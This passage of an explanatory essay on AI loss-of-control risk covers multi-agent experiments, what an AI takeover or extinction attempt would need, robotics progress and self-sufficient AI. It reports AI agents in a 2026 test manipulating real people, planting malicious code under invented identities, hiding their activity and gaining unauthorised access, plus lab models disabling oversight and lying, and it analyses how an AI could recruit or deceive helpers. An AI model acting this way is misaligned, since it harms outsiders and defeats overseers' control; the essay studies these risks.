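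Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures such as human oversight of critical decisions, taxes on AI revenue, and tracking what share of corporate decisions AI makes. They expect limits on AI to work mostly as stopgaps. The more a rule cuts into profits, the more reason companies have to get around it, and a country that held back alone could lose ground to others. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, identifies their shared assumption that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. That is a big assumption, because chip factories and power grids depend on the same institutions that fail in these scenarios. A serious breakdown might halt AI progress and give people a chance to recover.

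Another reason for hope is that owners keep legal control. Shareholders can dismiss an AI manager, and they still own the profits of an automated company. This is a good reply to the claim that all humans would lose power, but not to the fear that most would, because many people own little or nothing. Ownership may not last either. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution in a very strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Property rights also depend on courts and police, so owners would be safe only while the state was willing to enforce their claims against anyone with more money and better machines.

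The last is that people could have their own AI systems to represent them. If companies negotiate at machine speed, a citizen's AI delegate could keep up with them and press for what the citizen wants. Kulveit and colleagues list this among their proposals. Such delegates would restore some of the influence people lose by being slow, provided that many loyal delegates produce good results together. Researchers have begun to test this on a small scale.

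### Experiments with an agent for each person

In the study by Paliskara and colleagues that included the shared computing budget, every user had an agent that was not instructed to harm anyone. The researchers compared teams of separate agents with a single coordinator that served every user. They built 77 scenarios in four environments and usually ran each one 20 times for each arrangement.

One environment was a fully booked clinic. Urgent patients called during the morning, and each had its own agent, so a team had 17 to 52 members. To succeed, an agent had to book its patient before a deadline and find a new time for the routine patient it displaced. In some scenarios the caller gave all the facts at once, and in others the facts came out over two to five calls. The table gives the percentage of successes.

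| Model | Facts in one call: coordinator | Facts in one call: team | Facts over several calls: coordinator | Facts over several calls: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 83 | 71 | 85 | 70 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89 | 85 | 60 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97 | 93 | 93 | 57 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 90 | 90 | 70 | 45 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 92 | 83 | 76 | 68 |

Missing information explained only some of the failures. In 80% of the cases where facts were scattered and an Opus 5 team failed a patient, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end. Opus 5 agents often booked a later day rather than move a routine appointment, while Sonnet 5 agents offered a waiting list or advice instead. The researchers then told every agent to insist on a same-day visit, act on facts from other callers and book before ending the call. The success rate of Opus 5 teams rose from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's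 84%.

The other new environment is closer to the idea of a delegate. Between 4 and 16 people each had a personal assistant, and the assistants had to agree on a shared meal order or booking. One person made a specific request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did. In at least 94% of completed team runs, somebody had sent the request to the assistant that placed the order, but that assistant had received it before checking out in only 47–67% of runs. Assistants also made changes that went against the request in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of runs, and in more than half of the Claude runs an assistant made up a claim about a person.

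When the software blocked checkout until the assistant had read its messages, 73% of previously failed Opus 5 runs honoured the request, compared with 46% when the researchers only reran them. Giving one assistant sole control of checkout barely helped. So loyal assistants can fail their users because of how the shared software works, and whoever designs that software has a lot of influence over the result.

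### Harm that nobody thinks is their job

The agents in the sepsis experiment by Srinivasan and colleagues all served one client, yet teams of agents gave less weight to safety than a single agent did. To find out why, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished software, noticed that it would harm patients and tried to fix it.

Across the five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than teams. Adjusting for those three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points. This fits diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else, but it doesn't prove it, because teams may differ in other ways that go along with testing less. The model reading the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which could have affected what it recorded, although it had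 to support each positive finding with a quotation.

A second task gave weaker support. Agents built software to recommend 50 news articles from a set of 90, half of which were misinformation. They were supposed to keep misinformation to 5% and reach 5 million views. Even the most popular 50 articles would have reached only 4.3 million views, and 72% of them were false. Teams again did worse on safety, by 12 to 17 points with four of the models and by 3 with Mythos Preview. But Opus 4.7 was the only model for which testing, noticing and fixing explained part of the gap consistently.

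Srinivasan and colleagues point out that an agent that stays within its assigned task is often behaving sensibly, since agents that rewrite other people's work can cause harm too. Gradual disempowerment would also look like this from the inside, because every AI system would be doing its own job while no one was specifically responsible for looking after the public.

### From small teams to whole societies

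These experiments are better evidence of how small teams fail than of whether a society would lose control. The researchers designed the tasks to create conflicts, and Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models. The teams had at most 52 members, had no courts, elections or reputations, and couldn't learn from one failed run to the next. Real institutions have all three and can learn from failure, which could make them more robust.

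Other differences make the experiments too optimistic. The researchers could see what went wrong, change the instructions and start again. In a society becoming dependent on AI, the people responsible for fixing the problem might be losing the power to do so. No participant lost an income or a vote, so the experiments didn't test the central claim of Kulveit and colleagues, that institutions stop serving people they no longer need. History is probably better evidence on that, though no past society could do without nearly all its workers.

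Several of the best results came from remedies that put one agent in charge, as a coordinator, team lead or safety lead. Doing this across a whole economy would create the kind of central power that having many systems was supposed to prevent.

Hammond and colleagues (2025) distinguish miscoordination, where agents fail to work together, from collusion, where they work together against other people's interests. Karnofsky's uprising is collusion, and the obvious precaution is to limit private communication between agents. But that could make miscoordination worse. On the shared computing budget task, Opus 5 teams that couldn't communicate achieved 7% of the best possible result, less than a quarter of what teams that could communicate achieved.

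In the clinic, however, silent Opus 5 teams succeeded more often than talking ones (81% against 70%). The agents there could all read the same patient notes and calendar. Such shared records may be a safer way for agents to coordinate than private messages, because people can read them too.

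## What a serious threat would need, and how far network access and human help would go

AI systems that turned against people, whether one or a million, would need ways to affect the world outside their own computers. How much they would need depends on the outcome, and people fear different ones. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* collects guesses at "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton puts it at 10–20%, though he calls all such figures wild guesses, while the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%. Some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society, so two people could give very different numbers and still expect the same future.

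### Requirements for damage, takeover and extinction

The table covers cases where an AI system, or a group of systems working together, pursues a goal that conflicts with human interests. Large-scale damage means something like thousands of deaths or a long national blackout, with people still in charge afterward.

| Requirement | Large-scale damage | Takeover | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network access | Usually | Yes | Yes |
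| Money | Little or none | A lot, or influence over people who have it | A lot, until the economy collapses |
| Human helpers | Sometimes | Many | Many at first, none by the end |
| Control of physical systems | A few, briefly | Enough to enforce orders, possibly through people | Worldwide |
| Independence from human upkeep | No | No | Yes, with rare exceptions |

A system without network access can influence only the people who read its output. That might be enough to cause serious damage if, for example, engineers installed faulty software it had written for a power grid. A takeover requires following and directing events in many places at once, which nobody could do through a few readers. Extinction requires at least the same reach, because the attempt fails if people survive anywhere.

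A system that already has the skill and computing power can do damage through software for little money. Taking over a country costs far more, but a system that had won over a government could use the government's budget. Money would also help in the early stages of an attempt to cause human extinction, but it would become useless once society broke down and nobody accepted it.

A cyberattack may need no human helpers. Ruling would require many, because people would have to run the farms, power stations and armies until machines could. An attempt at extinction would depend on the same people at first, but it would have to continue after they died or stopped cooperating.

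To cause damage, a system might need to control a water plant for only an hour. To rule, it would have to be able to punish disobedience for years, though human rulers usually do this through soldiers and police. Killing everyone would require physical effects in every inhabited place, including remote islands.

The clearest difference between extinction and the other outcomes is that extinction would generally require an AI that could keep running without human upkeep. An AI ruler could rely on human technicians indefinitely, as dictators rely on farmers, and would then have a reason to keep them alive. If everyone died, no people would be left to repair the data centres. This would not prevent extinction if the AI did not need to survive and could kill everyone with a single act, or if a process kept killing people after the AI had stopped.

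Gradual disempowerment has no column because people would hand over the access, money and authority themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a large evidence review led by Bengio, calls this passive loss of control and distinguishes it from active attempts to undermine human control.

### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

In 2025 RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, published a study by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon on whether AI could kill everyone. The team left aside whether AI would try, and did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction. They started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread. Vermeer describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really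 Kill Off Humans?*

They examined nuclear war, disease and climate change. They concluded that even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive the explosions, radiation and nuclear winter.

Disease was a harder case. Suppose a disease infects everyone and kills 99.99% of them. With a world population of about 8.2 billion, the number of survivors would be

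8,200,000,000 × 0.0001 = 820,000.

Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. To leave only 5,000 survivors, a disease that infected everyone would have to kill about 99.99994% of people. The assumption that everyone gets infected matters even more than the death rate, because if 1% of people stayed isolated, 82 million would survive however lethal the disease was. The team still judged that engineered diseases could plausibly cause extinction, but an AI would also have to reach the communities that cut themselves off.

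Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone either, since people could move towards the poles. But much stronger greenhouse gases exist, and the team concluded that enough of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. An AI would have to organise their production on an industrial scale without international monitors stopping it.

The starting hypothesis therefore held up for nuclear war but not clearly for the other two threats. Vermeer's conclusion is that extinction would be very hard for AI to bring about, though not impossible, and that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. The team found that an AI would need four things:

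- an objective of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to carry on without people, because killing the last survivors would take further action after society began to collapse

An AI that lacked any of these would fail. Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone could build one with all four, perhaps unintentionally. Such an AI would need agency, but it wouldn't have to outperform people at everything. The persuasion and planning it would need are close to skills on Bostrom's list of six.

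Vermeer rejects shutting down AI development, because people value its benefits too much to give them up over a very uncertain catastrophe. He would rather reduce nuclear stockpiles, restrict the most dangerous greenhouse gases and improve surveillance for pandemics. These measures make sense whoever or whatever causes the danger, but they would do little to stop an AI that took power without trying to kill everyone.

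### Whether control would come first

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, replied that RAND should have examined how an AI could seize power rather than how it could kill everyone. People who seize power seldom do it by killing all their subjects. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after German aircraft bombed Rotterdam and killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the population. An AI that gained control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any method and over any length of time. The Observatory also objected that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three kinds of threat.

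The reply is strong because a takeover would make most of RAND's requirements easier to meet. A system in control would no longer have to hide, and it could order people to build the machines that would replace them. It also wouldn't need to aim for extinction from the start, since it might only later come to treat people as an obstacle. It would still have to be able to operate without human upkeep before the last people died, but it could spend decades preparing for that.

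The bombing of Rotterdam doesn't fully support the Observatory's argument, though. It worked because a German army had already invaded and could attack other cities. An AI would need a comparable way to carry out its threats. The Dutch also surrendered to an occupier they expected to live under, and people who believed an AI would eventually kill them would have less reason to give in. The occupation ended after five years because other countries kept fighting. To have "any length of time", an AI would have to control the whole world, or at least be safe from everyone outside its control. Its own technicians could also sabotage it for as long as it depended on them.

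Extinction still seems more likely to follow a takeover than to come from a direct attempt to kill everyone, because each stage would provide the means for the next. RAND's finding that killing everyone directly is very hard therefore gives little reassurance about takeover or what might follow it.

### What network access and money provide

"Network access" covers very different things. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes three features of the setting where an AI system is used. Criticality is how important the connected systems are, access is the set of channels through which the AI can affect the world, and permissions are the actions it has authority to take. A model that manages a company's cloud computing could create new computing resources and perhaps run copies of itself there. The same model answering questions for a shop's customers could do neither, even though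 both jobs require an internet connection.

Being connected to a network also doesn't give a system access to everything on it. Renting computers or opening a bank account usually requires proof of identity, and models tested in 2025 could not reliably pass the identity checks that cloud providers use. A highly skilled system might break into computers, but it would then have to stay hidden from their owners. Some important equipment has no internet connection.

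People may grant a system the access voluntarily, so it might never have to escape. The report predicts that competition will push companies to cut safeguards such as limited permissions when these are expensive or slow to develop. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that people could cause a loss of control by deliberately releasing highly agentic systems.

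A system that can act only through a computer can use money to get physical results, by paying for labour, equipment and transport. At $50,000 a year per person, $1 million would employ 20 people for a year. The $10 billion that Gooen imagined a good AI strategist having would employ 200,000, fewer than half the number the US Army has on active duty. A system would therefore do better to spend its money on a few people with unusual skills or authority than on hiring an army.

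An AI would also have trouble keeping the money. It can't ordinarily hold a bank account in its own name, so it would need a person or company to hold the money, which a bank or court could freeze. Large purchases also leave records. The AI would have to make the money first, and the models that started real businesses in Andon Labs' trial lost money. Theft might be faster, but it would give the victims a reason to investigate.

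### Helpers who are hired, persuaded or deceived

A system confined to computers could get physical work done through people. Many managers already send instructions to staff they have never met, and the AI-run shop in San Francisco had human employees.

A system could hire people by offering only a wage and a believable job, since someone who delivers a parcel or repairs a machine rarely asks what it is for. But many sensitive jobs require a licence, a background check or a meeting in person, and helpers may refuse once they can guess the purpose. The system would also have to check that they did the work. It could pay a second person to inspect it, but a system in hiding could hardly sue a contractor who kept the money without doing the job.

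A persuaded helper knows he is working for an AI and wants to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions people who believe human control over AI should be reduced, and people who become so attached to AI systems that they want to remove restrictions for ethical reasons. Such a person might be very useful, because he would keep working without pay and might already have access that the system lacks. These people would be much rarer than those willing to do an odd job for money. Hardly any persuaded helpers would knowingly help to kill everyone, including themselves.

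Deception can get help from people who would never knowingly give it. An official might carry out an order he thinks is from his superior, or a programmer might approve a change he thinks is from a colleague. This works until somebody checks, and rules that require two people to approve an action, or confirmation in person, are a serious obstacle to a system with no physical presence. A long deception also has to stay consistent across many conversations, because the people involved may compare notes.

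An AI could also make threats, but a threat is only serious if the AI can carry it out. The report quotes an early chatbot that told a user "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you". It had no means of blackmailing or hacking the user, who published the message.

The need for secrecy limits how many people a system can approach. Suppose it contacts strangers, and one in 1,000 agrees to help while one in 100 reports it to the authorities. To recruit ten helpers, it would have to contact about 10,000 people, and about 100 of them would report it. If it were more persuasive and chose its targets better, so that one in ten agreed, it would need to contact only about 100 people, and about one would report it. Superhuman persuasion could therefore be dangerous even if most people resisted it, because the system could find its helpers before many others heard of the attempt.

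How much human help can achieve also depends on the outcome. One careless employee may be enough to allow serious damage. A takeover would need many more people, but once a system seemed to be winning, some would obey out of fear or self-interest without being persuaded. An attempt at extinction would lose its helpers as they died or realised what was happening.

### The UK incident of July 2026

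In July 2026, AI agents tried to manipulate real people although nobody had told them to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, had asked seven models to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network as a cybersecurity challenge. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents went beyond the test in 10 of 122 runs and took 19 actions on the live internet aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

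In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

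The agents also sought help from other AI systems. One left public messages offering to work with agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Later agents found and used these. Separate runs could thus begin to cooperate through the open internet without a designer connecting them.

The test conditions were unusually permissive. UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the challenge appear solvable only by going beyond the intended limits, though agents sometimes misbehaved with correct instructions too. None of the agents broke out of the isolated environment or attacked AISI's own systems. The incident is evidence of what a model may do with access people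 have given it, but much weaker evidence that a model could gain such access itself.

AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and stopped the runs within about an hour. The institute admits that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, and that no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent.

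One possible excuse is that the model thought the people were part of the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by recreating the situation in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but on invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people, so a mistaken belief can't explain all of the behaviour. Models from other developers gave similar results.

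Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no further cases as serious. All four came from tests built by the same outside partner, which suggests that a careless set-up can give a model network access as effectively as a deliberate decision.

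### Abilities that present systems lack

In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that AI systems showed early signs of the abilities needed for loss of control, but not at levels that would make it possible. These abilities include planning long-term, deceiving, persuading, recognizing when they are being tested, evading oversight, and making copies of themselves that can keep running elsewhere. A system would have to use several of these together, over a long period and in real conditions, but experts disagree about which combination would be enough.

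Laboratory tests had produced parts of this behaviour. Models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then lied about it. One copied files falsely presented as its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a new server. But agents lost track of long tasks, adapted badly to surprises and could not reliably complete the steps needed to copy themselves in practice.

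The report's data on self-copying is already dated because it came from GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, which are several generations old. According to the report, the length of task agents could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it would increase a further 2.7-fold between February and December 2026. The July incident also involved deception aimed at real people outside a laboratory, but it did not show that an agent could recover from exposure and pursue a plan for months.

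METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June. The model solved some that no public model had solved, but it occasionally misread subtle instructions and prioritised poorly in an open-ended research task. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. The tests were too easy to establish an upper limit on Mythos 5's abilities.

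In August, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", as the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that assessment for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, though it removed nothing.

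Future risk depends on why the risk is low now. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 1% chance of being capable of causing a catastrophe, a capable model has a 20% chance of trying, and monitoring has a 50% chance of failing to stop it. The overall risk is then 0.1%. If the next model is certainly capable and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 10%. Better alignment or monitoring could offset the increase, but only if it arrived before the new capability.

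That capability may come from AI research itself. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed in November that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low. METR also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating research.

### A simulated attack by rogue agents

If a system did acquire the missing abilities, the outcome would depend partly on how people responded. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which participants played senior members of the US National Security Council. RAND ran it four times with 50 participants in total, of whom 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts.

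Each two-hour session began with a cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted vehicles, drones, water and power across the country. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories, and their goals were unknown.

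The participants found it hard to act before they knew who the attacker was. If it was China, they thought the attack would be an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. It would be hard to do both, and a government that guessed wrong might start a conflict with a country whose cooperation it needed. An AI could benefit from that confusion even if it hadn't planned it.

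Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. But the participants doubted that the government could shut down the right systems. It had no good list of vulnerable machines, private companies owned most of them, and many came from abroad. A broad shutdown would also cut off services people needed. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its response framework on the difference between situations where regaining control is extremely costly and those where it is impossible. A country that could not switch off its infected systems without losing its food supply might be in the first situation, and could end up in the second if it delayed.

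The exercise tests whether experienced people would know how to respond to such an attack. The participants had no time to prepare, and many thought that current capabilities would be insufficient. They asked for ways to analyse an unfamiliar AI quickly, backup systems for finance, food and health care, a plan written in advance, and a private channel to China. The exercise can't show how likely such an attack is, because the designers assumed that the agents had already spread, which present models have not managed to do.

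The participants also disagreed about whether to ask civilians to destroy machines that the agents might use, since some feared that people would wreck equipment needed for the recovery. Several suggested building physical shutdown switches into such machines, because an AI that had taken over a machine's software might also have disabled any switch that relied on that software.

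## Physical action and manufacturing

An AI could act physically by controlling machines that people have already built, directing people, or building its own machines. The agents in RAND's exercise were doing the first when they took over factories. People could stop the first two more easily, because owners can unplug a machine and workers can refuse instructions, whereas an AI that built, powered and repaired its own machines would not depend on people.

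Directing people could go well beyond hiring or deceiving a few helpers online. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, discusses an extreme version in which unskilled workers wear cameras and earpieces and AI systems tell them exactly what to do. Lee, a journalist who covers self-driving cars and other robots, thinks an AI could in theory run a whole society this way a decade or more before robots could replace the workers, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

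An AI could also use people to build its machines. In the interview *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan* (80000_Hours, 2026), Cotra expects that in the early 2030s AI will beat the best human experts at any remote computer task. Such systems could have people build robots for them, and within another year or two the robots might run chip factories, do repairs and gather raw materials without human labour.

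### Taking over machines that already exist

Michael Vermeer of RAND, who worked on the extinction study, also co-wrote *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), which warns that millions of robots may be "a software update away" from serving a criminal, a foreign state or a rogue AGI. Vermeer and his colleagues count self-driving vehicles and drones as robots, and expect robots to vastly outnumber the officials and soldiers who protect the United States from them. If many robots shared a security flaw, an attacker might gain control of them all at once.

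In one of their scenarios, hijacked vehicles and drones carry explosives to the oil and gas tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, while other vehicles block the roads that emergency services need. The attack endangers a million people and disrupts a third of the country's container shipping. Repairs could be slow because robots might have replaced many of the people who knew how to do them.

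None of this requires much dexterity, since a truck only has to reach a tank. The same fleet couldn't replace a transformer or run a chip factory. Existing machines could therefore help an AI cause terrible damage, and perhaps threaten a government, long before they could keep the AI running.

Vermeer and colleagues worry most about robots that combine mobility, skilled hands and enough onboard computing power to run advanced AI. A robot that carries its own model could keep working after someone cut its network connection. They recommend specialised designs, mandatory security standards and bans on the riskiest combinations, but found few, if any, comprehensive restrictions that wouldn't hurt economic competitiveness. Restricting a robot to one job makes it safer by limiting what it can do, which also makes it less useful.

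Better models may make robots harder to trick. Google DeepMind tests this with hundreds of harmful requests disguised as ordinary ones. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for an earlier robotics model. But if each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of working, an attacker who made 200 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who replaced the robot's software wouldn't need to trick the model.

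A robot can also do harm without an attacker. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when they only read about the situation, but much worse when they controlled a simulated robot in it. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had. The researchers designed the scenarios to expose failures, so real-world rates would differ. The models often failed to understand their surroundings, so the results are better evidence of incompetence than of hostile goals. But the results suggest that a company can't rely on text-only safety tests before it lets a model control a robot.

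### What robots could do in November 2026

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 10 November 2026) announced Google DeepMind's most capable model for turning camera images and instructions into robot movements. The company tried it at Mercedes-Benz plants in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid robots picked metal brackets out of loose bins in the order the production line needed and put them into the right containers. A separate model tracked the overall job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The robots succeeded 96% of the time.

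The trial took place in a working car factory, so it is better evidence than a laboratory demonstration. But as 凤凰网 notes, Google DeepMind didn't disclose how many attempts the robots made, how long the trial lasted or how fast the line ran. If 96% refers to single brackets, a robot would get 20 in a row right only 44% of the time. The trial also doesn't show that the robots cost less than workers, could run for months without repair, or could do any of the factory's other jobs.

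Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested a wider range of skills, but in simulation. General-purpose language models controlled a Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands, in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practiced each task five times, then attempted it in ten new scenes, keeping only the notes and code it had written. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 test attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

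Astra was perfect at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart from a conveyor, and every model could walk the robot to a goal without disturbing a package. But together the models got only five dishes into the dishwasher in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. A simulation can't show whether real motors would overheat or real fingers would wear out. The failures also don't prove that the hands were inadequate, since better control might have been enough.

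These results may soon be out of date. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five robot benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% over a year, then to 43% in the three months to November. Language models now hold the top two places, ahead of every system designed to control robots. But Playground also finds that robots are slow and that most tasks on real robots are unsolved.

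### Self-sufficient AI

Running everything an AI needs takes far more than working in a car factory. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) proposed self-sufficiency as a milestone that would be easier to define than AGI. A self-sufficient AI population is a set of AI systems, with their chips, robots, factories and power supply, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

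The AIs would depend on constant physical work to stay switched on. Robots would have to maintain the power stations, the grid and the data centres, and replace parts as they wore out. The AIs could at first make extra copies of themselves by improving their software, for example by training smaller models that need less computing power, but eventually they would need more chips. Making chips would involve mining very pure quartz, turning it into silicon wafers, and etching circuits into the wafers with lithography machines, which print the patterns using light. The AIs would also need new buildings and power sources. As materials ran short, they would have to find substitutes, and they might have to cope with pollution from their own factories or a magnetic storm from the sun.

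The milestone depends on deployment as well as ability. An AI might be clever enough to run a power station but still miss the milestone if people had never given it the robots it needed. Cotra thinks AI and chip companies would race to automate their operations once AI could handle them, and that regulation and habit would delay this by no more than a couple of years. This is more plausible for chip design than for mines and power stations, which take years to build no matter who operates them.

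Cotra holds that an AI would need to be self-sufficient to survive killing everyone, but not to take over, because a ruler can depend on the people it rules. An AI might start working towards self-sufficiency before it took control, by manipulating people into providing what it needs, perhaps in secret. Planned Obsolescence therefore warns against waiting for self-sufficient AI before putting safeguards in place. An AI trying to take control would probably try to reduce its dependence on people, so investigators could look for signs of this when trying to detect a takeover attempt.

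### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In a later essay for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines three thresholds for automation. Machines reach adequacy in an industry when they can produce something, however little, without people. They reach parity when removing the AI would reduce output more than removing the people would. They reach supremacy when removing the people would increase output.

Farming hasn't reached even the first threshold. Modern machines multiply what farmers can grow, but if nobody could do any farm work, the tractors would stand idle and output would fall to zero. The losses from removing people and from removing machines don't have to add up to 100%, because each makes the other more productive. The figures below are invented.

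| Stage | Change in output without people | Change in output without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | −100% | −40% |
| Adequacy | −95% | −60% |
| Parity | −70% | −75% |
| Supremacy | +5% | −99% |

Cotra applies the thresholds to AI research and to AI production, which covers chips, factories, power and everything else that AI runs on. She thinks that agents would probably get stuck within weeks if they replaced all the researchers today. But she wouldn't be totally shocked if they had already reached adequacy, and she expects them to reach it within a couple of years. People might not notice, because no company would hand its research to AI when AI could barely do it. She guesses that parity would take another couple of years, and supremacy one more year after that.

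She thinks the AIs that came out of this research could learn new skills from far less data, including how to operate robots, mines and chip factories. Production would then reach the same thresholds as people built enough robots and installed the AI in enough places. By the time AI production reached supremacy, every country would rely on a fully automated military, and she thinks a takeover would be trivial if the AIs wanted one.

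Machines can reach adequacy in production without being self-sufficient, because a self-sufficient population has to be able to grow. Suppose chips last five years, and the machines alone can replace only 10% of the original number each year. They have reached adequacy, but the stock of working chips would shrink to half its original size.

### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee's median estimate is about 50 years. He gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years and a 10–20% chance of never happening.

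Lee's pessimism comes partly from watching earlier robots. Six years before the debate, he wrote that Starship's delivery robots seemed about to be everywhere. They worked well at the simple job of carrying lunch along pavements at four miles an hour. The company has grown a lot, but its robots are still not everywhere. Waymo's self-driving cars now work too, but they need years to spread. Bhamidipaty and colleagues collect much older failed predictions, such as a South Korean minister's in 2005 that every household in the country would have a robot by 2020. This record is a good reason to distrust confident predictions about dates, but it comes from a time when robots had much weaker AI.

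Cotra and Lee disagree about whether that weakness was the main problem. Lee points to the human hand, which has many touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it. Cotra suspects that poor software has held robots back more than poor hardware. The November results favour her view, because language models not designed for robots made rapid progress. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, adds that people have farmed and welded with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. People have also used remote-controlled machines to perform surgery and build structures underwater. Factories could avoid some delicate work by mounting tools directly on robot arms, and Lee accepts that bigger knobs could make up for clumsy hands.

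Replacing workers' knowledge is a harder problem. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because thousands of workers know things that nobody has written down, such as which setting prevents a fault in a particular machine. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on much of this knowledge because automating the work is profitable. AIs might also be able to read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. But unlike humanity in Lee's example, they would have to restart production before their own chips wore out, so trial and error would be too slow if it took decades.

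Lee also doubts that automating a chip factory would bring large profits, because machines already do most of the routine work. Cotra answers that TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most advanced chips, can't supply as many as AI companies want. Automation could help it build factories faster and in more countries. The incentive to automate may be weaker further up the supply chain, where thousands of firms make obscure components. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do this work, much as one language model learned to code, write essays and answer history questions.

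They also disagree about how many people would still be needed near the end. Cotra guesses that today's AI population depends on tens of millions of people, and she can imagine this falling to thousands while millions of robots do the rest. Lee thinks thousands is far too low. Mines, forests and telephone lines are spread across the world, and a robot that can do 99% of a job still needs someone nearby for the other 1%. Keeping one person on duty around the clock at each of a supply chain's 100,000 sites would take about 420,000 people working 40-hour weeks, even if there was little for them to do.

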